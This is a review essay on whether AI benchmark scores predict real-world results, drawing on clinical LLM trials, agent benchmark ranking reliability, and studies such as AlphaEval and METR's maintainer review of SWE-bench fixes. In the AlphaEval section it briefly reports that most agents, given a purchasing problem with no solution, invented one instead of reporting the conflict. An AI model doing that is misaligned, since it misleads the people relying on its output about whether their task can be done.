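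GPT-4o had done well on a written test of similar work. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, experts rated its answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers 4.48 out of 5 on average. Such a score can't show how many patients the model would help. Only about one in 50 control patients had a treatment failure, so even perfect advice could have improved the outcome for only about that proportion of patients.

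### Better notes and better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether ratings of notes can be misleading. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study, which took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was revised.

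Across 660 visits, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of their notes in response to the feedback, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. Three academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But in the 491 visits with properly blinded ratings, the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement.

Laboratory tests supported the second view. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected.

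One explanation is that someone reading the notes can check only whether the plan fits what the health worker wrote down. If the health worker never asked about a symptom, neither the model nor the reader knows about it. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the model the symptoms the physician had recorded. Its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information explains only part of the problem.

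The health workers knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, and the physicians may have favoured plans that resembled their own. But the laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they make it harder to treat the improved notes in Nairobi as proof of better care. A benchmark that grades written answers has the same limitation as the academic reviewers.

### AMIE and its first real patients

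Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients itself, and was first tested with actors. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients in 149 scenarios consulted both AMIE and primary care doctors by text. AMIE matched the doctors overall and did better on some measures. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists compared a later version with 21 doctors on 100 cases that ran over several visits, and judged AMIE's management to be at least as good as the doctors'.

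Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tried AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Many of the researchers work for Google. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE resembles an agent in that it keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information to choose its next question, but it only produced text and did not order tests or prescribe.

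Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out a final diagnosis from each patient's record. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%). Its first suggestion was right for 55 of the 98 (56%). Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

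The study had no control group, and the comparison with doctors was not independent because the doctors received AMIE's suggestions before the visit, though some did not have time to read them. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, which AMIE might have influenced. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

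A physician watched every patient's conversation with AMIE by video and never had to stop one. With only 100 patients, though, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Physicians stepped in three times without stopping the chat: to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. The good safety record is therefore a result of AMIE and a supervising doctor working together.

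The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Randomization could provide the comparison group the Boston study lacked. AMIE can now also hold video consultations, but it has done so only with actors, and Google still describes it as a research system.

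### How people and workflow change the result

An advice tool helps only if clinicians follow its good advice, and following its bad advice does harm. In this invented example, clinicians make a mistake in 300 of 1,000 visits. The model warns them about 240 of those mistakes, but it also raises false alarms about 70 of the 700 good plans, and acting on a false alarm turns a good plan into a bad one.

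| Clinicians act on | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all warnings | 48 | 14 | 34 |
| 60% of all warnings | 144 | 42 | 102 |
| 60% of correct warnings and 20% of false alarms | 144 | 14 | 130 |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows, but the benefit varies almost fourfold. A benchmark measures the 240 and the 70, but not how clinicians respond.

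Clinicians are not always good at telling good advice from bad. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. In the Nairobi trial, experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% of them fully and 57% partly, and the experts thought the clinicians' choice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

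Training may help clinicians act on an AI tool's warnings. In the first month of the earlier Nairobi study, clinicians with AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then held sessions on cases where the tool had helped, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. That share fell to about 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been chance, to 12.7%.

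Coaching alone can't explain the improvement, because Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings in the first month. The two estimates are also imprecise, so the true effect may have changed less than they suggest. Still, the later trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so its result may be closer to what a clinic would get just by switching it on.

Timing also matters. An early design of AI Consult checked the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward changing it. Penda therefore moved the checks earlier, and chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models that might have given better answers. AMIE's developers similarly replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through the Boston study, because patients were waiting too long for replies. A clinic that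 chose a model on accuracy alone might choose one that its staff find too slow to use.

A clinician working with a model doesn't always do better than the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. A hospital may still have good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as legal responsibility or rare errors that the study was too small to reveal. But it can't assume that the person will catch the model's mistakes and follow its good advice.

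### How few agents have reached real care

There is much less evidence on clinical agents that can act on a medical record, as they do in MedAgentBench. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and concluded that the research is still concentrated in benchmarks and controlled evaluations. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition, requiring an agent to plan, use tools and correct itself. It found 43 studies, most of them in simulations or laboratories, with few clinical pilots or deployments. Researchers usually measured efficiency or diagnostic accuracy, and rarely measured patient outcomes.

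*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarizes several other reviews with similar findings. One covered 20 peer-reviewed studies of clinical agents from 2024 and 2025. None was a prospective multicentre trial, and 65% used synthetic or specially selected data. Another included seven studies, only one of which involved a system in use with real patients. The reviews define agents differently, so their counts can't be added together. Xu and colleagues' search ended in October 2025 and Njei and colleagues' in December, so newer trials may be missing.

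Testing an agent on real records is a cheaper intermediate step, and it can already reveal a large gap between benchmark and real-world performance. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* describes an agent that turns breast cancer reports into database entries. Depending on the model used, the agent scored between 93.8% and 99.0% on synthetic reports, but found only 61.8% to 87.7% of the relevant information in real ones. The first range measures accuracy and the second measures recall, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the difference between the best and worst models also grew, from about five points on the synthetic reports to 26 on the real ones.

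## Whether rankings carry over to new tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks

Someone choosing an agent often has no results from their own work and must rely on a ranking from another setting. The retailer, for example, knows only that model A beat model B on a public benchmark with somebody else's tasks and scaffold. Several teams have tested whether such rankings hold when the tasks, the scaffold or the whole benchmark changes, but they all compared tests with each other, and none observed an agent in deployment. If a ranking doesn't hold across these changes, the retailer has little reason to trust it for refunds, though even a ranking that does could still be wrong in deployment.

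### Separating the model from its circumstances

Psychologists led by Lee Cronbach developed generalizability theory to separate the causes of differences between people's test scores. For example, a pupil's mark on an essay depends on how well the pupil writes, but also on the question and the examiner. If a school wants to know who writes best, the effects of the question and the examiner are noise.

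In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. For a ranking of models, they use four quantities:

- σ²<sub>M</sub>, how much the models differ on average across tasks and scaffolds
- σ²<sub>MT</sub>, how much a model's advantage depends on the task
- σ²<sub>MS</sub>, how much it depends on the scaffold
- σ²<sub>e</sub>, everything else, including chance differences between runs

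With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{ts}}$$

Reliability is 1 if scores reflect only lasting differences between models, and 0 if they reflect only noise. The formula omits the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect doesn't change the ranking.

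Suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.29. The first three are invented, and the last is the fixed value this kind of statistical model uses for pass-or-fail results. The final column gives the chance that the better of two randomly chosen models also gets the higher score, assuming abilities and errors are normally distributed.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Calculation | Reliability | Chance of the right order |
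|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1/(1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066) | 0.63 | 79% |
| unlimited | 1 | 1/(1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0) | 0.67 | 80% |
| 50 | 3 | 1/(1 + 0.02 + 0.167 + 0.022) | 0.83 | 86% |

Adding tasks barely helps here, because the 0.5 for the match between model and scaffold stays in the denominator regardless of the number of tasks. Two more scaffolds would cut that term to a third of its current value.

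The calculation changes if the aim is to rank complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold. Any advantage a model gets from working unusually well with its scaffold then counts as signal instead of noise. If scaffolds also differ from each other with a variance of 0.5, and their advantages vary between tasks with a variance of 1, the same 50 tasks rank the systems with a reliability of 0.95. The retailer could rely on that figure if it used a scaffold from the benchmark, but 0.63 is more relevant if it writes its own.

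### How reliable the rankings are

Most of the results come from nine benchmarks on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nearly 30,000 runs. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed systems, but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Four of the nine benchmarks show that the number of tasks explains little of the variation in reliability.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
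|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Online-Mind2Web has the most tasks of the four and the least reliable ranking of models. Adding tasks would help the airline benchmark more than any of the other eight, but the gain would be only about 0.10.

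The low figures are uncertain because HAL used only two or three scaffolds on each benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the model rankings would be under two different scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577. Changing the scaffold may well change the ranking there, but the data can't show by how much.

Reliability can also be low because the models are similar. If the models in the invented example had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability of 50 tasks in one scaffold would fall from 0.63 to 0.30. A test that can separate a strong model from a weak one can therefore still be poor at ordering a shortlist of similar models, which is what most buyers have. The scores were less reliable than the rankings on all nine benchmarks, so a retailer checking whether a model meets a minimum standard has even weaker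 evidence.

In a small τ-bench experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, model rankings differed between scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet in another and came last in a third. Sonnet led Haiku by one task in three scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth. With 15 tasks, chance could account for all of these differences.

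Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks an agent completes, even when its total score stays about the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that, after accounting for general differences in ability and task difficulty, results on individual tasks vary more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds with equal scores could therefore suit different customers.

### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

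A model can also have an advantage that is specific to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking from a single benchmark has a reliability of about 0.44 as a guide to performance across varied agent tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability to 0.75, because these advantages partly cancel out. By the normal-distribution calculation above, the chance of ordering two models correctly would rise from about 73% to 83%.

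Running a few tasks from each of many benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71. These projections assume that the benchmarks are about equally informative, but they were not. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

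This advice suits a company that wants one model for many kinds of work. The retailer wants a model for refunds, so it would value one that is especially good at customer service. If A is better with customers and B is better at programming, an average over nine varied benchmarks could rank B first. The retailer would do better to spread its tasks over several customer-service tests with different policies, tools and simulated customers.

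### Agreement with outside benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues then checked their ranking against four benchmarks that they had kept out of the analysis. They compared ranking models by a plain average of their HAL scores with ranking them by an estimate of ability, adjusted for the tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks used to test each model. The adjustment matters because the models on HAL did not all take the same tests, so a plain average can favour a model that faced easier ones.

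They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that compares models in pairs.

| Outside benchmark | Models | τ, plain average | τ, adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Mean | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

The adjusted estimate ranked models more accurately than the plain average in all four comparisons, but each covered few models. On BFCL, seven models made 21 pairs, and the adjusted estimate ordered 18 of them correctly, compared with 15 for the plain average. On τ²-bench, the improvement was four pairs out of 15. The uncertainty range for the improvement included zero on every benchmark. The adjusted estimate also did better in a combined analysis of 52 results, with a τ of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the plain average.

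HAL has its own versions of SWE-bench and τ-bench, and the researchers removed each one before comparing HAL with the outside results for that benchmark, so the agreement doesn't come from shared tasks. The agreement suggests that some of what makes a model good on one agent benchmark also helps it on others. It isn't evidence about deployment, because all four outside results are benchmark scores too.

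### A contest with hidden tasks

One example of a ranking that failed comes from a contest on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. The contest had two tracks and 149 registered teams (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*). In the planning track, teams rewrote the prompt that produced the agent's plan. In the execution track, they rewrote the code that carried out the plan. Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared scaffolds rather than models.

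Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios while they worked. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios, which involved kinds of equipment the teams had not seen.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
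| Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The public ranking predicted the hidden ranking fairly well for planning but not for execution. The public leader in execution scored 72.7% in the public ranking and 45.5% in the hidden one, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. Although the contest had 149 teams, the execution result rests on only 13 entries, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

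The scores were also coarse, since each of the 11 scenarios was worth about nine points, and chance alone could easily move a team's score by 15 points. If the teams' real success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, we would expect scores on two sets of 11 scenarios to correlate at only about 0.3, even if both sets came from the same source and the teams kept the same order of ability. A near-zero correlation across 13 teams is therefore weak evidence that the hidden scenarios required different skills.

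Planning scores probably fell because the equipment was unfamiliar and because the organizers had picked each team's best public score from up to 50 attempts, which makes some regression to the mean likely.

The final ranking also depended on how the organizers combined the scores. The rules gave one component a weight of 10%, but it had almost no effect because it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. Across 80 reasonable ways of weighting the same results, the official winner came first in only 44%.

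### The same tasks with more files

Workplace benchmarks usually give the agent a small set of files chosen for each task, but an employee has to find those files among everything else. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured the difference this makes. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's historical records, which they rewrote to remove identifying details. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events, and each expert then picked the files an agent would need. The chosen sets had about nine items each, while some employees could see 775 files.

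Three agents did every task in both settings. The pass rate is the share of the tasks' 72 criteria that an agent's work met.

| Agent | With files chosen for the task | With all the employee's files | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% | 7.0 |
| All three | 76.7% | 68.0% | 8.7 |

The order stayed the same, but Grok lost about twice as many points as the others, so Claude's lead over it grew from 7.7 to 14.2 points. A buyer who used the first column to judge whether Claude was worth a higher price would have underestimated the benefit. With only three agents, the unchanged order is modest evidence that rankings carry over. On some individual tasks, the best agent differed between the two settings or was not the overall leader, but there are too few results per task to rely on.

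The agents lost points mainly because they didn't find the right material. They read enough evidence for 90.4% of the criteria when given only the chosen files, but for 72.8% when given all the files. When they read enough evidence, they passed about equally often, 82.7% and 84.2% of the time respectively. The benchmark with chosen files therefore measured how well these agents used evidence, but largely left out how well they searched for it.

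Swapping one expert's files for the other's also changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, even though the two experts had mostly picked the same items. Hua and Lian studied only eight tasks from one company, so another company's figures could be quite different. They also studied a reconstruction, and nobody at the original firm used the agents' work.

### Predicting agent scores from simple questions

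If one ability lies behind most agent benchmarks, simpler tests might predict the results. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried this with 14 models. They started with about 60,000 short items from 19 simple benchmarks, covering skills such as mathematics, following instructions and writing single function calls. For each of four agent benchmarks, they picked 100 items on which the models' results tracked their agent scores, and fitted a formula to predict the agent score from the answers. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the items and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

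| Agent benchmark | Average error in points | Spearman's ρ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

These are good predictions for about a hundredth of the cost. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, have the smallest error but the least accurate ranking of models, which can happen when the models' scores are close together.

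The items chosen to predict a benchmark score do not always resemble the benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 65 of the 100 items chosen to predict its scores test image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the leading models most sharply, while most of the models can already pass the simple coding items. The image items seem to predict the score because strong models do well on both, not because repairing software requires looking at images. The prediction could fail if a developer trained a model specifically for image understanding or for software repair.

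The researchers acknowledge that the method also depends on new models resembling the ones used to choose the items. All the agent scores came from a single scaffold, and three of the four benchmarks are about software. The results therefore don't show whether 100 simple questions could predict how a model would handle refunds in the retailer's own scaffold.

*APTBench* (2025) finds that general benchmarks predict agent performance poorly, which seems to contradict PACE. It compares total scores on three general tests with scores on three agent benchmarks. The leading models' totals on the general tests were too close together to predict much. PACE avoids this problem by keeping only the items that still separate the models, so both findings can be right.

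### One shared ability or many separate ones

This evidence could mean that agents differ mainly in a general ability that shows up in almost any test, so a good ranking carries over. It could also mean that an agent's score reflects skill with one set of tools, files and rules, so the rankings can change in a new setting.

The best evidence that a shared ability underlies benchmark scores comes from studies of many models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard, including two benchmarks from the τ-bench family. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Statistical tests supported a single dominant factor, so one number per model could reproduce most of the pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*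 (2026) also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies used results from the company Artificial Analysis, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

Part of this factor is progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's factor. Removing this time trend lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data are also compatible with no drop. A ranking that includes two-year-old models will look very consistent across benchmarks, but the retailer is choosing between models released within a few months of each other.

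Zhu also tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from the other 11 benchmarks in the set. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and describing each model with three factors instead of one explained 81%. This small advantage disappeared with a different type of prediction method. The leaderboard's operator ran every model in the same scaffold, so the analysis couldn't detect models that do well only in particular scaffolds.

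Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues (2026), tested five types of agent and five models on six benchmarks without adapting the agents to each one, according to Rodionov's *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). The choice of model explained more of the difference in performance than the type of agent, which favours the first reading. But Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report that the correlation between Exgentic's rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, depending on which benchmarks were compared. The winner on one benchmark would be a sensible choice for the other if the correlation were 0.85, but at 0.32 the ranking would be only weak evidence.

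Rodionov's experiments show that a score can depend on the setup. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. A scaffold written for these games scored higher than a general one with the same model, even though it supplied no extra rules or solutions. One difference was whether the model or a script restarted lost games. When a script restarted them for the general agent, that closed 34% to 60% of the gap. The agent already had instructions for restarting but followed them less reliably than the script did.

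Some scaffold improvements do carry over. Rodionov also added a general instruction that encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. This raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 in all four configurations tested, by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and on a set of mazes in seven of eight comparisons, but made no consistent difference on Terminal-Bench. The higher-scoring runs also cost more, so the agents may have done better partly because they spent longer on each game.

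The two readings are largely compatible. General ability varies widely between the weakest and strongest models, and that gap persists through most changes of task and scaffold. Between two models of similar strength, the difference in general ability is small, and differences in how well they fit a particular scaffold or set of files can easily be larger. The retailer can reasonably use a public ranking to rule out weak models, but not to determine whether A beats B at refunds.

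### Three proposed tests of predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that benchmark designers measure how well their rankings carry over and publish the result. It describes three tests for AssetOpsBench, each with a larger change than the one before. The right-hand column gives the retailer's equivalent of each test.

| Test | What changes | A version for refunds |
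|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | different tasks of the same kinds | rank the agents on half of the refund requests, then on the other half |
| Transfer between subsets | a different kind of task | rank them on exchanges and address changes, then on refunds |
| Altered wording | the same task, phrased differently or with irrelevant details added | rewrite "last week" as a date range, or add a complaint about the weather |

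The second and third tests address real weaknesses. The researchers cite an industrial benchmark on which the success rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors, and fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were as vague as those of real operators. Success rates can therefore drop sharply, but these figures don't show that the order of the agents changed, which is what the three tests measure.

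The proposal also sets two conditions that together would count as evidence that current rankings carry over too poorly. The correlation between a benchmark ranking and the new one must be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, and one of the top three agents must drop out of the top five in at least 10% of the splits. The researchers commit to publishing a refutation if their conditions fail.

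But the 0.85 threshold needs a correction for chance. If two sets of tasks each rank the agents with a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation between their scores is only 0.8, even when the same agents are truly best on both. Small benchmarks would then appear to support the researchers' position just because they are small. The contest's correlations of 0.69 and −0.13 are both below the threshold, but with 11 scenarios on each side, they probably would have been anyway. A better comparison would use the first test as a baseline. If two halves of the refund requests correlate at 0.8, and exchanges correlate with refunds at 0.5, the difference of 0.3 roughly measures the effect of changing the task.

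Another condition is too easy to meet. The researchers propose a new score for ranking agents, and its top ten should overlap with the ordinary top ten by less than 0.85. Overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists that differ by a single agent overlap by 9/11, or 0.82, so any difference in membership would meet the condition.

The score starts from an agent's average and subtracts points if its rank changes between tests or its results vary between tasks. This rewards consistency, which a buyer may want, but an agent that came third on the benchmark and first on every other test would lose points even though its rank improved. The score also behaves oddly on pass-or-fail tasks because it measures variation as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. That gap is zero for an agent that passes 80% of its tasks and the maximum for one that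 passes 70%. The researchers present the formula as a proposal and have not yet chosen its weights.

Nobody has yet run all three tests. Even if AssetOpsBench passed them, that would show only that its rankings hold up within AssetOpsBench. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues say they have no data connecting those rankings with results in real plants, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises.

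## How benchmark scores compare with results in real work

Other researchers have tested agents in conditions closer to deployment, rather than comparing two benchmarks. Some build tests from companies' own tasks, some ask people who would use an agent's work to judge it, and a few follow people who use agents in their jobs. But the studies closest to real work seldom include benchmark scores for the same agents, so they can rarely show whether those scores predicted the results.

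### Tests built from companies' own tasks

In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned work from seven companies into 94 test tasks, spending about a month with each company. One company first asked for a tool to convert Word documents into a format that software can read. Meetings revealed that the agent would also have to identify the phases of a clinical trial and extract the trial's rules. The researchers kept the tasks as vague as the original requests, because working out what a client wants is part of the job.

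AlphaEval did not observe live use. The agents ran in isolated test environments, and no customer relied on what they produced. Lu and colleagues tested six models in four commercial scaffolds, though not in every combination. The overall score, out of 100, is the average across six fields of work. These are the results for two of the models:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
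| Claude Code | 64.41 | 39.47 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | not tested |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 54.91 |
| Codex | 53.45 | 47.59 |

Opus 4.6 did better wherever both models ran, but its lead varied from 6 to 25 points.

The 11-point difference between Opus 4.6's scores in Claude Code and Codex is probably real, but its 2.6-point lead in Claude Code over Cursor may not be. Lu and colleagues ran the top configuration three times and report a 95% confidence interval of ±1.83 points, but this is the standard deviation of the three runs. The usual calculation of a 95% confidence interval from three runs gives about ±4.5 points.

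Average scores across all 14 configurations ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. In one human resources task, the agent reads 24 CVs and picks six candidates for an internship, and a program compares its choices with the company's real interview decisions. If the company interviewed six people, picking at random would score 25 on average, so a score of 30 would be very poor. However, another recruiter might disagree with many of the company's choices, so a low score could reflect either bad judgement or a reasonable difference of opinion.

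Some of the failures would matter a lot in real work. For example, when a purchasing problem had no solution, most agents invented one instead of reporting that the requirements conflicted. Other failures would matter less, such as a sound analysis in the wrong format, which an employee might fix in a few minutes.

Opus 4.6 was also the LLM judge, so its grading could have been biased towards its own work. It agreed with two human experts on 85% and 90% of 1,000 grading decisions. Bias can't explain all of its lead, because it also scored highest in purchasing, where a program checked the main tasks.

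Lu and colleagues describe AlphaEval's top score of 64.41 as evidence of a substantial gap between research and production. But the score alone can't measure such a gap, because AlphaEval's tasks and scoring rules differ from those of other benchmarks. An agent could score 64 on AlphaEval and 80 on τ-bench simply because AlphaEval's tasks are harder.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

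The companies in AlphaEval helped write its scoring rules, but software applied them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead asked the kind of people who would have to accept the work to judge it. It used SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI describes as 500 real bug fixes from 12 popular Python projects, most of them simple. An agent passes a task if its change to the code passes the project's tests. In real projects, a maintainer also reviews each change before merging it into the shared code.

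Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The projects had merged all 47 human fixes, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary.

METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half the changes that passed the tests. The models' average adjusted score with maintainers was 24 percentage points lower than their average score on the automatic tests, and the gap was 35 points without the adjustment.

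The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human fixes. The true approval rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The reviewers may also have recognized some of these fixes, which would have raised the measured 68% and made the models look worse by comparison. Neither problem is large enough to eliminate the gap.

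The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. Other changes broke different parts of the software or failed to fix the original problem, so the tests had missed a bug. A company might fix the first kind of failure with a few minutes of editing, but the second could reach customers.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in these projects often check one particular change, so they can fail other valid solutions. METR examined 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. In this sample, the tests were much more likely to pass unacceptable work than to fail good work.

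METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a change after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportion may differ for current models.

Models with similar test results in the study also appeared to differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests with 61 changes, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR judged its code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. METR also found signs that maintainers' approval was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was not significant when the analysis included only the leading model of each period.

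### Freelance projects and research results

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, applies a similar standard to freelance work. Its 240 projects include design, video, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch met that standard on only 2.5% of projects. The figure is more than a year old, so current agents may do much better. The evaluators also stood in for the clients, who might have forgiven a small fault or been stricter about something they particularly wanted.

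In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions and had the original researchers judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people may be unusually strict about work on their own questions. But the outcome shows why a benchmark that tests only whether an agent can write and run experiments could overestimate the agent's value to a research team, which also needs the experiments to answer its question.

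### Why so much of the evidence comes from software

Software is unusually easy to study because programmers already record every change, who reviewed it and whether the project accepted it. Few other jobs leave such a complete record. Many software projects are also public, so researchers can rerun an old task and ask the same kind of reviewer to judge a new answer.

Benchmark designers have also concentrated on software. Zora Wang and colleagues matched more than 10,000 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to types of US jobs, according to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about their study. A task could match several types.

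| Type of job | Matching benchmark tasks | US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million |
| Management | 676 | 11 million |

As in the merge study, evaluators of other kinds of work probably check only some of the properties that matter to the person who has to use it. For example, a refund can leave the database in the right state while the message to the customer is rude or confusing. But there is no reason to expect the same proportion of rejections. There are fewer acceptable ways to process a refund than to write a piece of code, so a database check may miss less.

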